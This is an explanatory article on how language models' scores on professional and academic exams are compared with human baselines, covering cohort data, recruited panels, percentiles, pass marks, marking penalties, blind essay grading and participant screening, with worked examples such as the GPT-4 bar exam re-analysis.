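# Comparing Language Models with Human Test-Takers on Domain Knowledge Exams

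## What a human baseline is and what it is for

A domain knowledge exam tests how much a person knows about one subject, such as medicine, law, accountancy or network security. Examining bodies write these exams for people, but AI researchers also give them to language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Reports of the results often describe a model as "above" or "below" human level. Such statements compare the model's score with a human baseline, which is the score of a stated group of people on the same test.

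A domain knowledge exam is a fixed set of questions, which test designers call items. Most items are multiple choice. The score is the percentage of items on which the test-taker's answer matches the answer key, which lists the answers that count as correct. *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020) introduced MMLU, one of the best-known exams for language models. This benchmark, or standard test for comparing models, has 15,908 questions in 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to professional law. Students collected the questions from free online sources, including practice material for the United States Medical Licensing Examination (USMLE). Each question has four options, so random guessing scores about 25%.

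### Why 72% means little by itself

Suppose a model scores 72% on an exam. That score would comfortably pass on USMLE questions, where the pass mark is around 60%. It would pass even more easily in Indian chartered accountancy, where candidates need 40% on a single paper and 50% across a group of papers, according to *Large Language Models Acing Chartered Accountancy* (2025). The same score would fail an online course about shipping dangerous goods, where the pass mark is 75%, and the Cisco networking certificates, where candidates typically need about 80%.

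The spread is just as wide when the comparison is with people's actual scores. *Artificial Intelligence in Cardiology Examination* reports that 153 physicians averaged 72.5% on Poland's specialist exam in cardiology in spring 2025, so a model that scored 72% would be about average among them. On the much harder questions of *MedXpertQA* (2025), senior medical students and trainees got only about 42% to 46% right, so a model that scored 72% there would be far ahead of them.

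Human baselines for the same test can differ widely. On MMLU, Hendrycks and colleagues reported that unspecialised workers hired online scored 34.5%, and they estimated expert accuracy at 89.8%. The largest version of GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, scored 43.9% in 2020, about nine points above the online workers but less than half the estimated expert score.

### Where the human score comes from

There are two ways to obtain the human score. One is to use the published results of an exam cohort, meaning people who sat a real exam, usually because they wanted a licence or a university place. These cohorts can be very large. *Alvorada-Bench* (2025) compares models with the more than four million students who took Brazil's national university entrance exam in 2024.

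The other way is to recruit people, usually for pay, to take the benchmark. A new benchmark has no exam cohort, so its makers have little choice but to do this. For *Soohak* (2026), a set of mathematics problems that runs up to research level, the organisers assembled five teams whose members ranged from olympiad medallists to published mathematicians. Their stated aim was to give later models "an interpretable reference point for difficulty". A panel can be as small as one person. In *Scoring-Rule Sensitivity in LLM Evaluation* (Pall, 2026), a single non-specialist answered 60 questions on Indian financial regulation and scored 80%. Pall presents the figure only as a reference point, not as an estimate for any population, but it still gives a reader some idea of whether a model's score of, say, 85% is good.

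Either kind of score is supposed to represent a larger population, called the reference group, such as first-time bar candidates or biology graduates, but it may not. *Who is the Pronoun Pro?* (2026) tested whether the best model beats "mean human accuracy" at deciding whether the word "they" refers to one person or several, and found that this mean depended on which people took the test. Crowdworkers scored about 69%, whether or not they had described themselves as experts in English, while a group of local students of English scored 80.8%. A model that scored 75% would therefore beat the human mean if compared with the crowdworkers but not if compared with the students.

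Some published baselines are only loosely based on how people performed. The 89.8% for MMLU combines the scores of very strong candidates on real exams with what Hendrycks and colleagues call "an educated guess" for subjects where they had no such data. Keppler, Elbez and Hagenmeyer (2026) tested no experts for *CyberCertBench*, a benchmark built from security certificates, and instead used the typical 80% pass mark as their "human expert baseline". The pass mark may still be a sensible target for a model, but it is the score a certifying company requires and doesn't show how certified professionals would do on these questions.

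### Average, percentile, pass mark, best person

To judge a model against a list of human scores, someone must choose which feature of the list the model has to beat. Four choices are common.

The usual human baseline is the average score of a group of test-takers. It is easy to compute, but it can change easily with who is in the group, which may include people who barely prepared.

A model at the 90th percentile scored higher than about 90% of the human test-takers. Unlike a raw percentage, a percentile accounts for the difficulty of the exam. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (OpenAI, 2023), which made the claim of a top-10% bar exam result, also reports scores on the Graduate Record Examination, an American test for admission to postgraduate study. GPT-4 scored 163 out of 170 on the quantitative part, roughly the 80th percentile, and 169 on the verbal part, roughly the 99th. Percentiles are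 less precise when an exam has few grades. GPT-4 earned the highest grade in Advanced Placement Biology, a course for American secondary school students, but 15% of the students had earned it too, so OpenAI could place it only between the 85th and 100th percentiles. Results can also be given as ranks, as in *Would an LLM Match into a Residency?* (2026), which converts scores on Spain's exam for medical specialty training into places among the real candidates.

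Examiners set the pass mark for their own purposes. A licensing body, for example, wants to keep out people who are unsafe to practise, so most candidates who have finished their training may score well above the mark. About 90% of candidates pass Japan's medical licensing exam each year. A pass therefore shows only that a model scored at least as high as the weakest candidates admitted to the profession.

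The best person's score is the most demanding of the four baselines, and it gets harder to beat as the group grows, since the best of four million people will nearly always outscore the best of ten. *Soohak* uses an even stricter baseline by pooling its five teams and crediting the humans with every problem that at least one team solved. Only Gemini-3-Pro beat that combined result on the 79 problems the teams attempted.

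In an invented example, ten candidates sit a licensing exam with a pass mark of 75% and score 51, 56, 62, 66, 70, 71, 74, 77, 82 and 91. Researchers also pay five people with degrees in unrelated fields to take the exam, and these five score 38, 44, 47, 52 and 59. A language model scores 72.

| Yardstick | Exam cohort of ten | Model (72%) | Recruited panel of five | Model (72%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
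| Average | 70% | above | 48% | above |
| Percentile | six of ten score lower | 60th | all five score lower | above everyone |
| Pass mark | 75% | fails | 75% | fails |
| Best person | 91% | below | 59% | above |

Here, it is true both that the model outperforms the average candidate and that it would not get a licence. It is also true that the model beats every human tested, if that means everyone on the panel, but this claim leaves out who was on the panel.

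The average also depends on which scores are kept. If the examiners in the example kept only the passing scores, the three that remained would average 83%, and the model would go from two points above the average to eleven below it with the same answers. The dangerous goods course excludes low scores in a similar way. *Evaluating Large Language Model Performance on International Maritime Dangerous Goods Code Compliance* (2026) reports a raw candidate average of 88.4%, but the platform does not record scores below 75%, and candidates can retake the test as often as they like.

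The label on a human score can obscure what the score measures. Nananukul and Kejriwal (2026), in *From Small to Large*, tested fourteen models on four sets of medical questions and took their human scores from a table in *Can large language models reason about medical questions?* (Liévin, Hother and colleagues, 2022). For MedQA, a set of USMLE questions, the table lists a human "passing score" of 60% and a human "expert score" of 87%. Hendrycks and colleagues had earlier given the same 87% for USMLE candidates at the 95th percentile. If the expert score comes from that figure, the "expert" is a very good examinee who may never have treated a patient alone, and "above expert level" means scoring in the top 5% of candidates.

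### Higher score, more knowledge, more competence

When a model beats a suitable human baseline, writers tend to confuse three claims: that the model scored higher on this test, that it knows more about the field, and that it would be better at the work.

Checking the claim that the model scored higher than people on this test is mostly a matter of counting correct answers. The claim could still be wrong if the answer key has errors or the test has too few items to tell a real difference from luck, but test results are the right kind of evidence for it.

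Nobody can directly observe whether a language model knows more about a field than human test-takers do. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) uses the social science term "construct" for a quantity like this, and contrasts it with height, which anyone can measure with a tape. Test scores are only indicators of knowledge. For a score to support a claim about knowledge of the field, the items have to be a fair sample of the field, and right answers have to come from knowing the material. *A Benchmark for LLM's Understanding of Middle School and High School Science* (2026) is cautious on this point, claiming only that its scores show performance and leaving underlying competence open.

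Both conditions can fail. Keppler and colleagues collected their items from websites where candidates share exam questions, and they point out that people tend to post the ones they found difficult or surprising. They also found that scores varied across areas of cybersecurity, which a single overall score would have hidden. The best models met the 80% mark on general Cisco material, but no model scored above 62.4% on questions about configuring the products of one vendor, Fortinet.

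Nananukul and Kejriwal gave twelve models the same medical questions with and without the answer options. Average accuracy fell from 82.3% to 50.9% without them, so part of what a multiple-choice score measures is the ability to recognise or work out the right option from the list. Some questions, such as those that ask "which of the following", can be nearly unanswerable without the list, so the lower score does not show that the models know only half of the material. The study has no human scores for the open version. People would presumably score lower on it too, and it would be useful to know by how much.

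An exam score is less direct evidence of competence at the work than of knowledge. *Medical Large Language Model Benchmarks Should Prioritize Construct Validity* (2025) describes the USMLE as a check of the basic knowledge that a doctor needs before starting to practise. The exam doesn't test everything a doctor must be able to do, but it works reasonably well for people because a candidate who has learned enough to pass has usually spent years on wards, talking to patients and watching senior colleagues, and has picked up much that the exam leaves out. The University of Sydney's *AI is failing 'Humanity's Last Exam'* (2026) similarly argues that a good bar exam result lets us predict that a student will become a competent lawyer, but that the prediction rests on what we know about students. A model has been trained quite differently, so we would need separate evidence that its exam scores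 correlate with good work.

The evidence so far suggests that high exam scores may not predict how well models do practical work. *Gold vs. Translation* (2026) cites research in which high scores on medical exam benchmarks such as MedQA did not predict how well models handled real clinical records. *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025), in a review of exam studies on models up to 2025, finds that models repeatedly did well on multiple-choice questions but poorly on tasks that call for structured argument and practical judgment. These findings concern particular models, and newer ones may do better. Benchmark papers often acknowledge the limits of exam scores. *From KMMLU-Redux to KMMLU-Pro* (2025), which draws on Korean professional licensing exams, acknowledges that text-only multiple-choice items cannot cover everything those exams assess, and *Reassessing High-Performing LLMs on Polish Medical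 Exams* (2026) warns against reading high scores as proof that models "outperform doctors". *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) lists generalizing from a narrow test to a whole occupation among common pitfalls.

None of this makes the models bad at the work. An exam score is weak evidence about it in either direction.

### The position in late 2026

On most professional exams with published results, leading models now score higher than the average candidate. In *Textbook-level medical knowledge in large language models*, Liu, Okuhara and colleagues (2026) gave four models from 2025 the Japanese medical licensing exam. All four passed, with scores of 95.6% to 97.2%. On the hardest questions, which fewer than 70% of medical students had answered correctly, the models got 87% to 93% right. In *Alvorada-Bench*, all twenty models beat the Brazilian student average in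 humanities, natural sciences and languages, and the weakest fell below it only in mathematics. In *Construct Validity of Frontier Large Language Models*, García-Hidalgo and Campos Pavón (2026) report a best result of 94.8% on Spain's four specialty exams of January 2026.

Comparison with the average candidate usually no longer distinguishes one strong model from another, so whether a model reaches human level depends on which other people it is compared with. The Fortinet questions are one exception, although the newest models in that test dated from 2025. In the tests that Nananukul and Kejriwal ran in September 2026, the best models scored 94.7% on MedQA, above the "expert" score of 87%. On MedMCQA, a set of questions from Indian medical entrance exams, the same models scored 83.8%, which is 34 points above the pass mark of 50% but six points below the "expert" score of 90%.

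The gap between a model and human test-takers can be smaller when the humans are highly trained, even when the baseline is their average score. The candidates in the Polish cardiology exam were physicians completing years of specialist training. ChatGPT-5 scored 79.2% on the exam's 120 questions, while the candidates averaged 72.5%, and the difference was not statistically significant.

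## Borrowing the scores of people who sat the real exam

Researchers can use the published results of an exam cohort for free. The cohort is usually much larger than any panel they could pay for, and most of its members studied hard for the exam. But because the researchers did not collect the scores themselves, they have to make the model's result comparable to the scores as published.

### From exam paper to percentile

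To test GPT-4, OpenAI used either the most recent publicly available official exams or practice exams from 2022 and 2023 study books. Practice exams may be easier or harder than the real exam, which is where the published human scores come from. Past official exams avoid this problem, but the model may have been trained on them.

Next, the model answers the questions and someone marks the answers. Marking is simple for multiple choice, but essays need a human marker. OpenAI hired one or two contractors with grading experience to mark each set of formal essays. It also ran the multiple-choice questions on a version of GPT-4 from 1 March 2023 and the written questions on an unfinished version from 23 February, so some of its overall scores combine results from two slightly different models.

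Few exams report a plain percentage, so researchers have to convert the result to the official scale. For the quantitative part of the Graduate Record Examination, OpenAI multiplied the share of correct answers by 40 and added 130. GPT-4 got 33 of 40 questions right, which gives 163. For the SAT, an American university entrance test, OpenAI used a conversion chart from a test preparation website, and for Advanced Placement exams it used calculators from a study site. Small conversion errors can matter a lot because a few points can change the percentile substantially. Without access to images, GPT-4 scored 157 on the same quantitative test, which put it at about the 62nd percentile instead of about the 80th.

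Finally, the researcher looks up the converted score in a table of human results. Each table describes one group of candidates, often from a single sitting, which may be the wrong group for the comparison. When OpenAI tested GPT-4 on the 2022 edition of the AMC 12, an American school mathematics competition, the human results for that year were not out yet. OpenAI used two tables from November 2021 instead and reported the widest range they allowed, the 45th to the 66th percentile. This range is imprecise, but it shows how uncertain the lookup was. OpenAI gave no such range for the bar exam, where the choice of table mattered just as much.

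### GPT-4 and the bar exam

The Uniform Bar Exam, which many American states use to license lawyers, is scored out of 400 points. Half come from 200 multiple-choice questions, known as the Multistate Bar Examination (MBE), and half from six essays and two longer writing tasks. In March 2023 OpenAI announced that GPT-4 had scored 298, which it put at about the 90th percentile of test-takers. Newspapers and legal scholars repeated the claim widely.

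OpenAI's report cites sources for its percentiles on other exams but not on the bar exam. The National Conference of Bar Examiners (NCBE), which writes the exam, does not publish percentiles for it. The best clue to the source is a footnote in a draft paper by the outside team that ran the test for OpenAI, which mentions a percentile chart "from a recent exam administration". The best-known charts of this kind came from Illinois, which published them until 2019 for its own, similar exam. A score of 300 is at the 90th percentile on the Illinois chart for February 2019, while GPT-4's score is at about the 68th on the chart for July 2018.

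The February chart is therefore the likely source, although OpenAI has not confirmed it in the report. New law graduates normally take the bar exam in July. Most people who sit it in February have already failed it at least once, and they score lower than first-time candidates.

A re-analysis published in 2024 estimated where GPT-4 would stand among more suitable groups of test-takers. It assumed that scores follow a normal distribution, or bell curve, which is fixed by its average and its standard deviation (a measure of how widely scores spread around the average). First-time candidates average 143.8 on the MBE, the multiple-choice half of the exam. Examiners scale the written half to match, so the average for the whole exam should be about twice that, or 287.6. The re-analysis calculated the standard deviation from New York's pass mark and pass rate, which show what share of people score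 below a given mark and, together with the average, determine the width of the curve.

| GPT-4 compared with | Whole exam | Multiple choice | Written half |
|---|---|---|---|
| February candidates | about 90th | about 95th | about 69th |
| July candidates | about 68th | about 86th | about 48th |
| First-time candidates | about 62nd | about 79th | about 42nd |
| Candidates who passed | 45th to 48th | about 69th | about 15th |

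The re-analysis gives two percentiles for GPT-4 on the whole exam among those who passed, the 48th in its summary and the 45th in its results. The 45th fits its assumptions better. Out of every 100 first-time candidates, about 62 scored below GPT-4, and about 30 of those 62 scored below 270, the most common pass mark. Removing those 30 leaves 70 candidates, of whom 32, or roughly 45%, scored below GPT-4.

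Nobody disputes that GPT-4 passed. It scored 28 points above that pass mark, and when the re-analysis repeated the multiple-choice half, GPT-4 got 75.6% of the questions right, compared with 75.7% originally. The re-analysis changed the estimate of how far GPT-4 outscored people. "Top 10% of test-takers" was a misleading description because readers would naturally think of ordinary law graduates. The comparison with people who passed is the most relevant one for anyone who wants to know how the model compares with lawyers, but candidates gain little from scoring above the pass mark, so they have no strong reason to try.

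GPT-4's score also depended on the prompt. It got 70.9% of the multiple-choice items right with only an instruction to answer the question, and 79.5% with a tailored prompt that included worked examples. That increase would move it from the 64th percentile to the 87th among first-time candidates on this half of the exam, a larger change than the one produced by switching the comparison group from February to July candidates.

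### How the mix of candidates changes a percentile

A cohort of first-time and repeat candidates is a mixture of two groups, and a model's percentile in the mixture is a weighted average of its percentiles in each:

percentile in the cohort = (share of repeaters × percentile among repeaters) + (share of first-timers × percentile among first-timers)

In an invented example, first-time candidates average 280 points and repeaters average 260, both with a standard deviation of 20. A model that scores 300 is one standard deviation above the first-timers' average and two above the repeaters' average, so it outscores about 84% of first-timers and 98% of repeaters. If 70% of the cohort are repeaters, the model outscores about 94% of all candidates (0.7 × 97.7% + 0.3 × 84.1%). If 20% are repeaters, it outscores about 87%.

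| Model's score | Among first-timers | Among repeaters | Cohort with 70% repeaters | Cohort with 20% repeaters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 84th | 98th | 94th | 87th |
| 270 | 31st | 69th | 58th | 39th |

The mix of test-takers matters more for a mediocre score than for a very good one. A model that scores 270 would be above the median in one cohort and well below it in the other, while a model that scores 340 would beat nearly everyone in either.

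These shares are realistic. NCBE (2026) estimates that about 71% of the 18,063 people who took the MBE in February 2026 were repeaters. The Bar Examiner's *First-Time Exam Takers and Repeaters in 2025* (2026) reports that repeaters made up 71% of Illinois candidates in February 2025 (535 of 754) and 18% in July (407 of 2,268). Illinois's first-timers may include people who failed in another state, so the true shares of repeaters could be a little higher.

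The gap between the groups is less stable. In July, repeaters have averaged about 16 points less than first-timers on the 200-point MBE scale, which is close to one standard deviation, as in the example. In February 2025 the gap was about 6 points, or 0.4 standard deviations. Above the Law's *February Bar Exam MBE Score Sinks to All Time Record Low Again* (2025) gives averages of 135.1 for first-timers and 129.0 for repeaters, and The Bar Examiner gives a standard deviation of 15.6 for that sitting.

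One reason is that February first-timers are weaker too. In Illinois in 2025, 53% of them passed, compared with 84% of July first-timers. So comparing a model with new law graduates requires a table for July first-timers, or an estimate of one, rather than a February table with the repeaters removed.

### When people and models answer different questions

Scores from the right group of people are no help if they come from a different set of questions. This often happens with exams that contain pictures. *BLUEX* (Almeida, Laitz and colleagues, 2023) collected 1,095 multiple-choice questions from the entrance exams of two leading Brazilian universities, Unicamp and the University of São Paulo. The models tested could read only text, so *BLUEX* scored them on the 638 questions without images. The human figures came from the universities and covered the whole exam. GPT-4 scored 74.8%, compared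 with a student average of 52.1% and an average cutoff of 86.3% for medicine, the most competitive course.

Almeida and colleagues acknowledge the mismatch. Its effect depends on whether students found the image questions harder than the rest, which can't be determined from the averages. If students did ten percentage points worse on image questions, their average on the text questions alone would be about 56%. GPT-4 would still be far ahead, but LLaMA 65B, an open model from Meta that scored 54.2%, would go from just above the average student to just below.

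Questions with images can also be kept in the exam for models that cannot see. OpenAI did this by replacing each image with a marker, which makes the model's score a lower bound. In *Examining the Behavior of LLM Architectures*, Locatelli, Miranda and colleagues (2024) gave models the version of the ENEM, Brazil's national university entrance exam, written for people with impaired vision, in which a detailed description follows each image. The models therefore answered nearly all the same questions as the students, although a description may make a question easier or harder than the picture did.

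A mismatch of years is harder to notice. *Alvorada-Bench* compares models with Brazilian students on "ENEM 2024", but its student baseline comes from Locatelli and colleagues, whose data are from the 2022 exam. The models therefore answered the 2024 questions that didn't need an image, while the students answered the complete 2022 exam. If the 2024 exam was easier, the models look better than they should.

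That probably does not matter for the best model, o3, which scored at least 94% in every subject and 100% in languages, but it could matter for the weakest, GPT-4.1 Nano.

The student figures also may not be ordinary averages. Locatelli and colleagues list the share of correct answers at eight levels of family socioeconomic status, and it rises from 47% at the lowest level to 77% at the highest. All eight figures for languages are multiples of 2%, as they would be if each were a count of correct questions out of fifty (forty common ones, plus five in English and five in Spanish). The other subjects show a similar pattern. Averages over many thousands of students would not all be such round numbers. It looks as if the table counts a question as correct when the most popular answer in the group was right. A score calculated this way can be far from that of a typical student. If *Alvorada-Bench*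 drew on this table, then its models beat the students' collective vote, which is different from beating the average student.

### Penalties for wrong answers

Some exams subtract marks for wrong answers to discourage guessing. On these exams, a model's percentage of correct answers can't be compared with the candidates' marks unless the model's score is adjusted with the same deduction.

Ros-Arlanzón, Gutarra-Ávila and colleagues (2025), in *When AI models take the exam*, did this properly. They gave five models the final exams of four courses at a Spanish medical school and compared the results with 442 student exam scores. (The number of different students may be smaller, since one person could have sat more than one course.) Each question had four options, and the mark out of ten was

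mark = (correct − R × incorrect) × 10 / number of questions

where R was 0.25 in two courses and 0.33 in the other two. Blank answers cost nothing.

Suppose two students each know the answers to 60 of 100 questions and nothing about the rest. One leaves the other 40 blank and gets a mark of 6.00. The other guesses, and on average gets 10 more right and 30 wrong. With R at 0.25, the guesses gain 10 points and lose 7.5, for a mark of 6.25. The two marks are close, but one student has 60% of the answers right and the other 70%. Comparing the model's percentage correct with student marks would therefore give the model credit for its guesses but not the students.

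The prompt described the penalty and advised leaving a question blank if unsure, but the models answered every question. That was sensible under these rules, because a blind guess gains a little on average when R is 0.25 and breaks even when R is 0.33. Students who left blanks out of caution may have lost marks, but not many. Someone who skipped 20 of 100 questions would have gained, on average, about an eighth of a mark by guessing when R is 0.25, or about a third of a mark if they could first rule out one option on each question.

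The actual gap was far larger. The models averaged 8.75 across the courses, and the students averaged 5.76. Students did worst in infectious diseases, where they averaged 4.28. The best student in that course got 7.85, while OpenAI's o1 got 9.88. In neurology, the best student got 9.73, ahead of every model except o1. The exams came from a single university, but marking rules can't easily explain the models' lead over the average student there.

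The ranking of the models is less reliable. On the cardiovascular exam, Copilot and Gemini could not take the questions with images and skipped them, as in BLUEX. They came first and second, ahead of three models that answered the full exam.

### Essays, and what blind marking fixes

A formula doesn't help with essays, because their scores depend on who marks them and what the marker knows about the writer. The marking of GPT-4's written answers on the bar exam had several weaknesses. The markers were lawyers on the team that ran the test, with no reported training as bar examiners, and they did not report using the official scoring guide. They compared GPT-4's answers with "representative good answers" published by Maryland, but the scores those answers received are unknown. The markers also knew at first which answers were GPT-4's. They later sent samples to independent lawyers who did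 not know, and those lawyers gave the same scores or higher ones.

Real bar examiners practise on a shared set of essays until their scores agree. If examiners trained this way had given GPT-4's essays 131 instead of 140, the model would have dropped from about the 42nd percentile of first-time candidates to about the 24th on this half of the exam.

Akarajaradwong, Lertprasertphakorn and colleagues (2026) avoided several of these problems in *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* by running a mock Thai bar exam. Forty-two law students and legal practitioners preparing for the real exam answered three new essay questions by hand, under supervision and within three hours. Eight models answered the same questions, with instructions to write like a student. The organisers transcribed the models' answers into the standard answer booklets, gave every candidate a number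 and shuffled the booklets. The three examiners, all certified to mark for the Thai Bar Council, did not know that models had written some of the answers.

The models averaged 13.1 points out of 30, and the people averaged 12.0. Claude 4.6 Opus and Gemini 3.1 Pro were the best models with 20 points each, one point behind the best human. GPT-5.4 Pro scored 16, and the other five scored between 8 and 12. The usual pass mark is 15. Akarajaradwong and colleagues write that two of the eight models passed (25%), compared with 36% of the people, but their table shows three models above 15. Three passes would make the models' rate 37.5%, slightly higher than the human rate. Because there are only eight models, one pass more or less changes which group has the higher rate.

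This study avoids most of the problems above because it did not borrow its human scores. The same examiners marked people's and models' answers to the same questions, so no one had to convert scores. The marking was blind, so examiners could not mark a model generously out of surprise or harshly out of resentment. A model's prose might still give it away, but these examiners had no reason to look for model-written answers.

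Blind marking does not correct for how strict or lenient an examiner is. In this study a different examiner marked each question, so each score in the results comes from one person. To see how much this mattered, the organisers had all three examiners mark the same fifteen answers. The three scores were within two points of each other on ten of them. The examiners disagreed widely on three answers to the second question, in which the candidates had reached the right conclusion without citing the section of the law that justified it. The marking rules do not cover that case. Examiner A gave these answers 1, 1 and 2 points out of ten, and the other two gave them between 6 and 8.

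Two of those answers would each have scored six points lower if examiner A had marked them instead of examiner B, who marked this question for everyone. The two best models passed by five points. A strict examiner would also have given lower marks to people who made the same omission, so the comparison of averages may be less affected than any one candidate's pass or fail.

### The two human figures in MMLU

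The human figures for MMLU, the 57-subject benchmark from 2020, show how far a borrowed baseline can be from the performance of any real group of people. The lower figure, 34.5%, does at least come from people who took the test. Hendrycks and colleagues gave it to workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay, but do not report how many took part or how many questions each one answered. The score is about ten points above random guessing, which is unsurprising for people without specialist training answering questions on professional law and medical genetics.

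The higher figure, 89.8% for "expert-level accuracy", is an estimate rather than the result of people taking MMLU. It combines the exam scores of candidates at the 95th percentile with guesswork.

The number would be hard to interpret even without the guesses. The 95th-percentile scores come from the real exams, while the benchmark contains freely available practice questions, a mismatch like the one in the Brazilian comparisons. Different people reach the 95th percentile in medicine, law and accountancy, so the figure describes an imaginary team with a top candidate in each subject. A single person would score much lower, and a team of experienced professionals might score higher or lower.

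An estimate like this is a reasonable target, and its exact value hardly mattered in 2020, when the best model scored about half as high. It mattered more by 2023, when OpenAI reported 86.4% for GPT-4. That is 3.4 points below the "expert" level, and a few different guesses about the subjects without exam data could have put that level below GPT-4's score.

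## Recruiting, screening and paying a panel

Researchers recruiting a panel must decide whom it should represent, where to find those people, what to pay them, which questions to give them and whose answers to discard. Any of these choices can change the human baseline by several points.

Some benchmarks combine a panel's scores with published exam results. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Polishing Every Facet of the GEM*, tested models on 1,524 Korean grammar questions from four official exams. For two of the exams, they used published results based on more than 10,000 responses. The other two, a high school qualification exam and the civil service exam, had no public statistics. For each of these, they recruited a separate group through an online research company and collected at least ten answers per question. Their human average of 63.0% therefore mixes school students who sat national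 tests with people who were paid to answer online.

### Finding the right people

Researchers need to choose the reference group first, because it determines where they recruit. For comparisons of general ability, *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) proposes a demographically representative sample of adults who have at least finished upper secondary school. A subject exam usually calls for a narrower group, such as nurses or network engineers, which is harder to find.

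Crowdwork platforms such as Prolific and Amazon Mechanical Turk (MTurk) can supply many participants quickly, but researchers mostly have to rely on what participants say about themselves. *When AI Gives Advice* (2025), a study of advice about well-being, recruited 161 Prolific users who said they worked in teaching, therapy, coaching, human resources or similar jobs. Earlier clients also had to have approved at least 95% of each person's tasks. A high approval rate suggests that someone works carefully, but it isn't evidence of their profession.

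Professional networks make it easier to know who the participants are. For *CyberMetric*, a benchmark of cybersecurity knowledge, Tihanyi, Ferrag and colleagues (2024) found 30 volunteers through their own social networks, universities, research institutions and large consulting firms. But volunteers select themselves, and people who agree to spend an hour having their expertise tested may be more confident than colleagues who decline. Panelists recruited through a few contacts may also share the same training.

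Universities can reach students easily, and students can be a better choice than self-described experts. In the pronoun study described earlier, the students outscored the self-described experts.

### Screening and pay in SuperGLUE

SuperGLUE, published in 2019, shows how much panels can differ within a single benchmark. Its ten tests cover reading and inference in English rather than domain knowledge, but *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* (Declerck, Tedeschi and colleagues, 2023) traced how each test's human score was obtained. By 2023 the best systems outscored people on six of the ten tests, and the human baseline ranked eighth on the overall leaderboard.

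| Test | Panel | Hourly pay | Items people answered | Combined by | People | Best model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WiC: does a word have the same meaning in two sentences? | annotators who were not dictionary experts | not given | 300 of 1,400 | average | 80.0 | 77.7 |
| RTE: does one sentence follow from another? | crowdworkers who passed a practice test | $17 | 500 of 3,000 | vote of five | 93.6 | 96.0 |
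| BoolQ: yes-or-no questions about a passage | crowdworkers at or above the median in practice | $23.75 | 100, or 3% | vote of five | 89.0 | 92.4 |
| MultiRC: questions about several sentences | four native speakers | not given | all 166 | vote of four | 81.8 | 89.6 |

(The best model is the highest scorer on that test among the five strongest systems overall.)

The screening rules differed too. For RTE, candidates had to get at least 65% of 20 practice examples right. With two options per example, about 13% of people guessing at random would pass. For BoolQ and five other tests, the organisers gave people 30 practice examples per test and admitted only workers who scored at or above the median. This removes the weaker half of applicants, whether they were careless or found the task hard.

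Screening by practice score helps if the baseline is supposed to show what attentive, practised readers can do, but it makes the baseline too high if the aim is to show what an ordinary person can do. The problem is worse on a knowledge exam, because a practice test made of similar questions will reject people who don't know the subject, and the baseline may need to include them.

Pay ranged from $3.60 an hour for ReCoRD, a reading test with 2,257 crowdworkers, to $23.75 for BoolQ. Declerck and colleagues suggest that the low rate may be one reason people scored lower on ReCoRD (91.7) than the best system (96.4). That is plausible, but people also scored below the models on BoolQ, where they earned over six times as much. The tests differ in too many other ways to isolate the effect of pay. That would require giving the same questions to similar people at different rates.

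Researchers can also pay for good answers. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), a standard for reporting tests of models' chemical and biological abilities, describes a fictional panel of experts who earn $200 an hour, plus $50 for scoring above 60%, $100 for above 70% or $200 for above 80%. A bonus like this encourages people to think hard about difficult questions, but it also encourages them to look up the answers, so it works best when researchers can watch the participants or when the rules allow searching.

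### Dividing up the questions

People get tired answering the thousands of questions a model can answer in one run, so researchers usually give them fewer, as SuperGLUE did. Tihanyi and colleagues wrote 10,000 questions and gave their volunteers 80. An expert took 40 to 60 minutes to answer those 80.

A comparison can still be valid when people answer only a random sample of the questions. Their average on the sample is a fair, though less precise, estimate of their average on the full test. The best comparison is with the models' scores on the same questions, because a small sample can happen to be easier than the rest of the test. Tihanyi and colleagues report such scores for their 80 questions. SuperGLUE compares people's scores on a sample with models' scores on the full test.

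Another solution is to give each person different questions. *Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results* (Luo, Rechardt and colleagues, 2024) did this with BrainBench, a test made from summaries of recent neuroscience papers. Each item shows two versions of a summary, one real and one with altered results, and the test-taker picks the real one. Each expert answered only nine of the 300 items. The program tracked how often each item had come up and drew the next person's items from those used least. With 171 people in the final analysis, each item received about five answers.

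This design covers the whole test and shows which items people find hard, but it reveals little about individuals. The experts averaged 63.4%. If they were all equally able and the items equally hard, about three of the 171 would be expected to get all nine of their items right by luck. A perfect top score from such a panel would therefore mean almost nothing, although the average is useful.

### Careless participants

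Some participants click through a test without reading it, and on a four-option exam they score about 25%. If 15 people in a panel of 100 do this while the other 85 average 70%, the human baseline falls to about 63%. A model that scores 66% then appears to beat people, even though it scores below the average of those who read the questions.

Researchers identify inattentive participants with catch trials, questions that anyone paying attention should get right. Luo and colleagues put two among the nine real items and dropped anyone who missed either. They also dropped people who never moved the sliders for rating their confidence and expertise, and people who admitted to cheating when asked at the end. These rules removed 31 of the 202 recruits. Luo and colleagues also discarded individual answers given in under five seconds or about studies that the expert recognised.

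Two catch trials with two options each are a weak filter, since someone guessing at random passes both a quarter of the time. Careless answers are still unlikely to explain BrainBench's result. The models averaged 81.4%, while the experts scored only 66.2% even when Luo and colleagues kept just the top 20% on each item by self-rated expertise. The experts were unpaid, so they had little reason to sign up and then click at random, but also no financial reason to work through a hard item.

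Longer tests have room for more attention checks. *HumanVQA* (Kang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which tested people on questions about images, used eight and allowed two failures. Of the 100 people in its online panel, 84 passed all eight.

Exclusion rules designed for surveys can distort the human baseline on an exam. *Just Be Human* (2026), an experiment on distinguishing people from language models, recruited 1,000 people on Prolific and excluded 86. Of these, 29 failed an attention check, 13 left the survey empty or incomplete, one finished in under 90 seconds, and 43 took longer than 15 minutes. Taking that long on a short survey may mean that someone stepped away, but slow participants on a knowledge exam may be working through the difficult items, and removing them could lower the baseline.

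Fixing the exclusion rules before seeing any scores prevents researchers from choosing the rule that gives the most convenient baseline. *When AI Gives Advice* preregistered a rule excluding anyone who spent less than 15 seconds on more than half of the rating screens.

Removing questions changes a baseline as much as removing people does. *Humanity's First Exam* (2026) is a benchmark of questions meant to be easy for people and hard for models. It tested each of 315 candidate questions on four people, who averaged 80.3% accuracy. It then removed every question that fewer than three of the four answered correctly, made some further cuts, and kept 136. The same people's accuracy on those questions was 90.8%.

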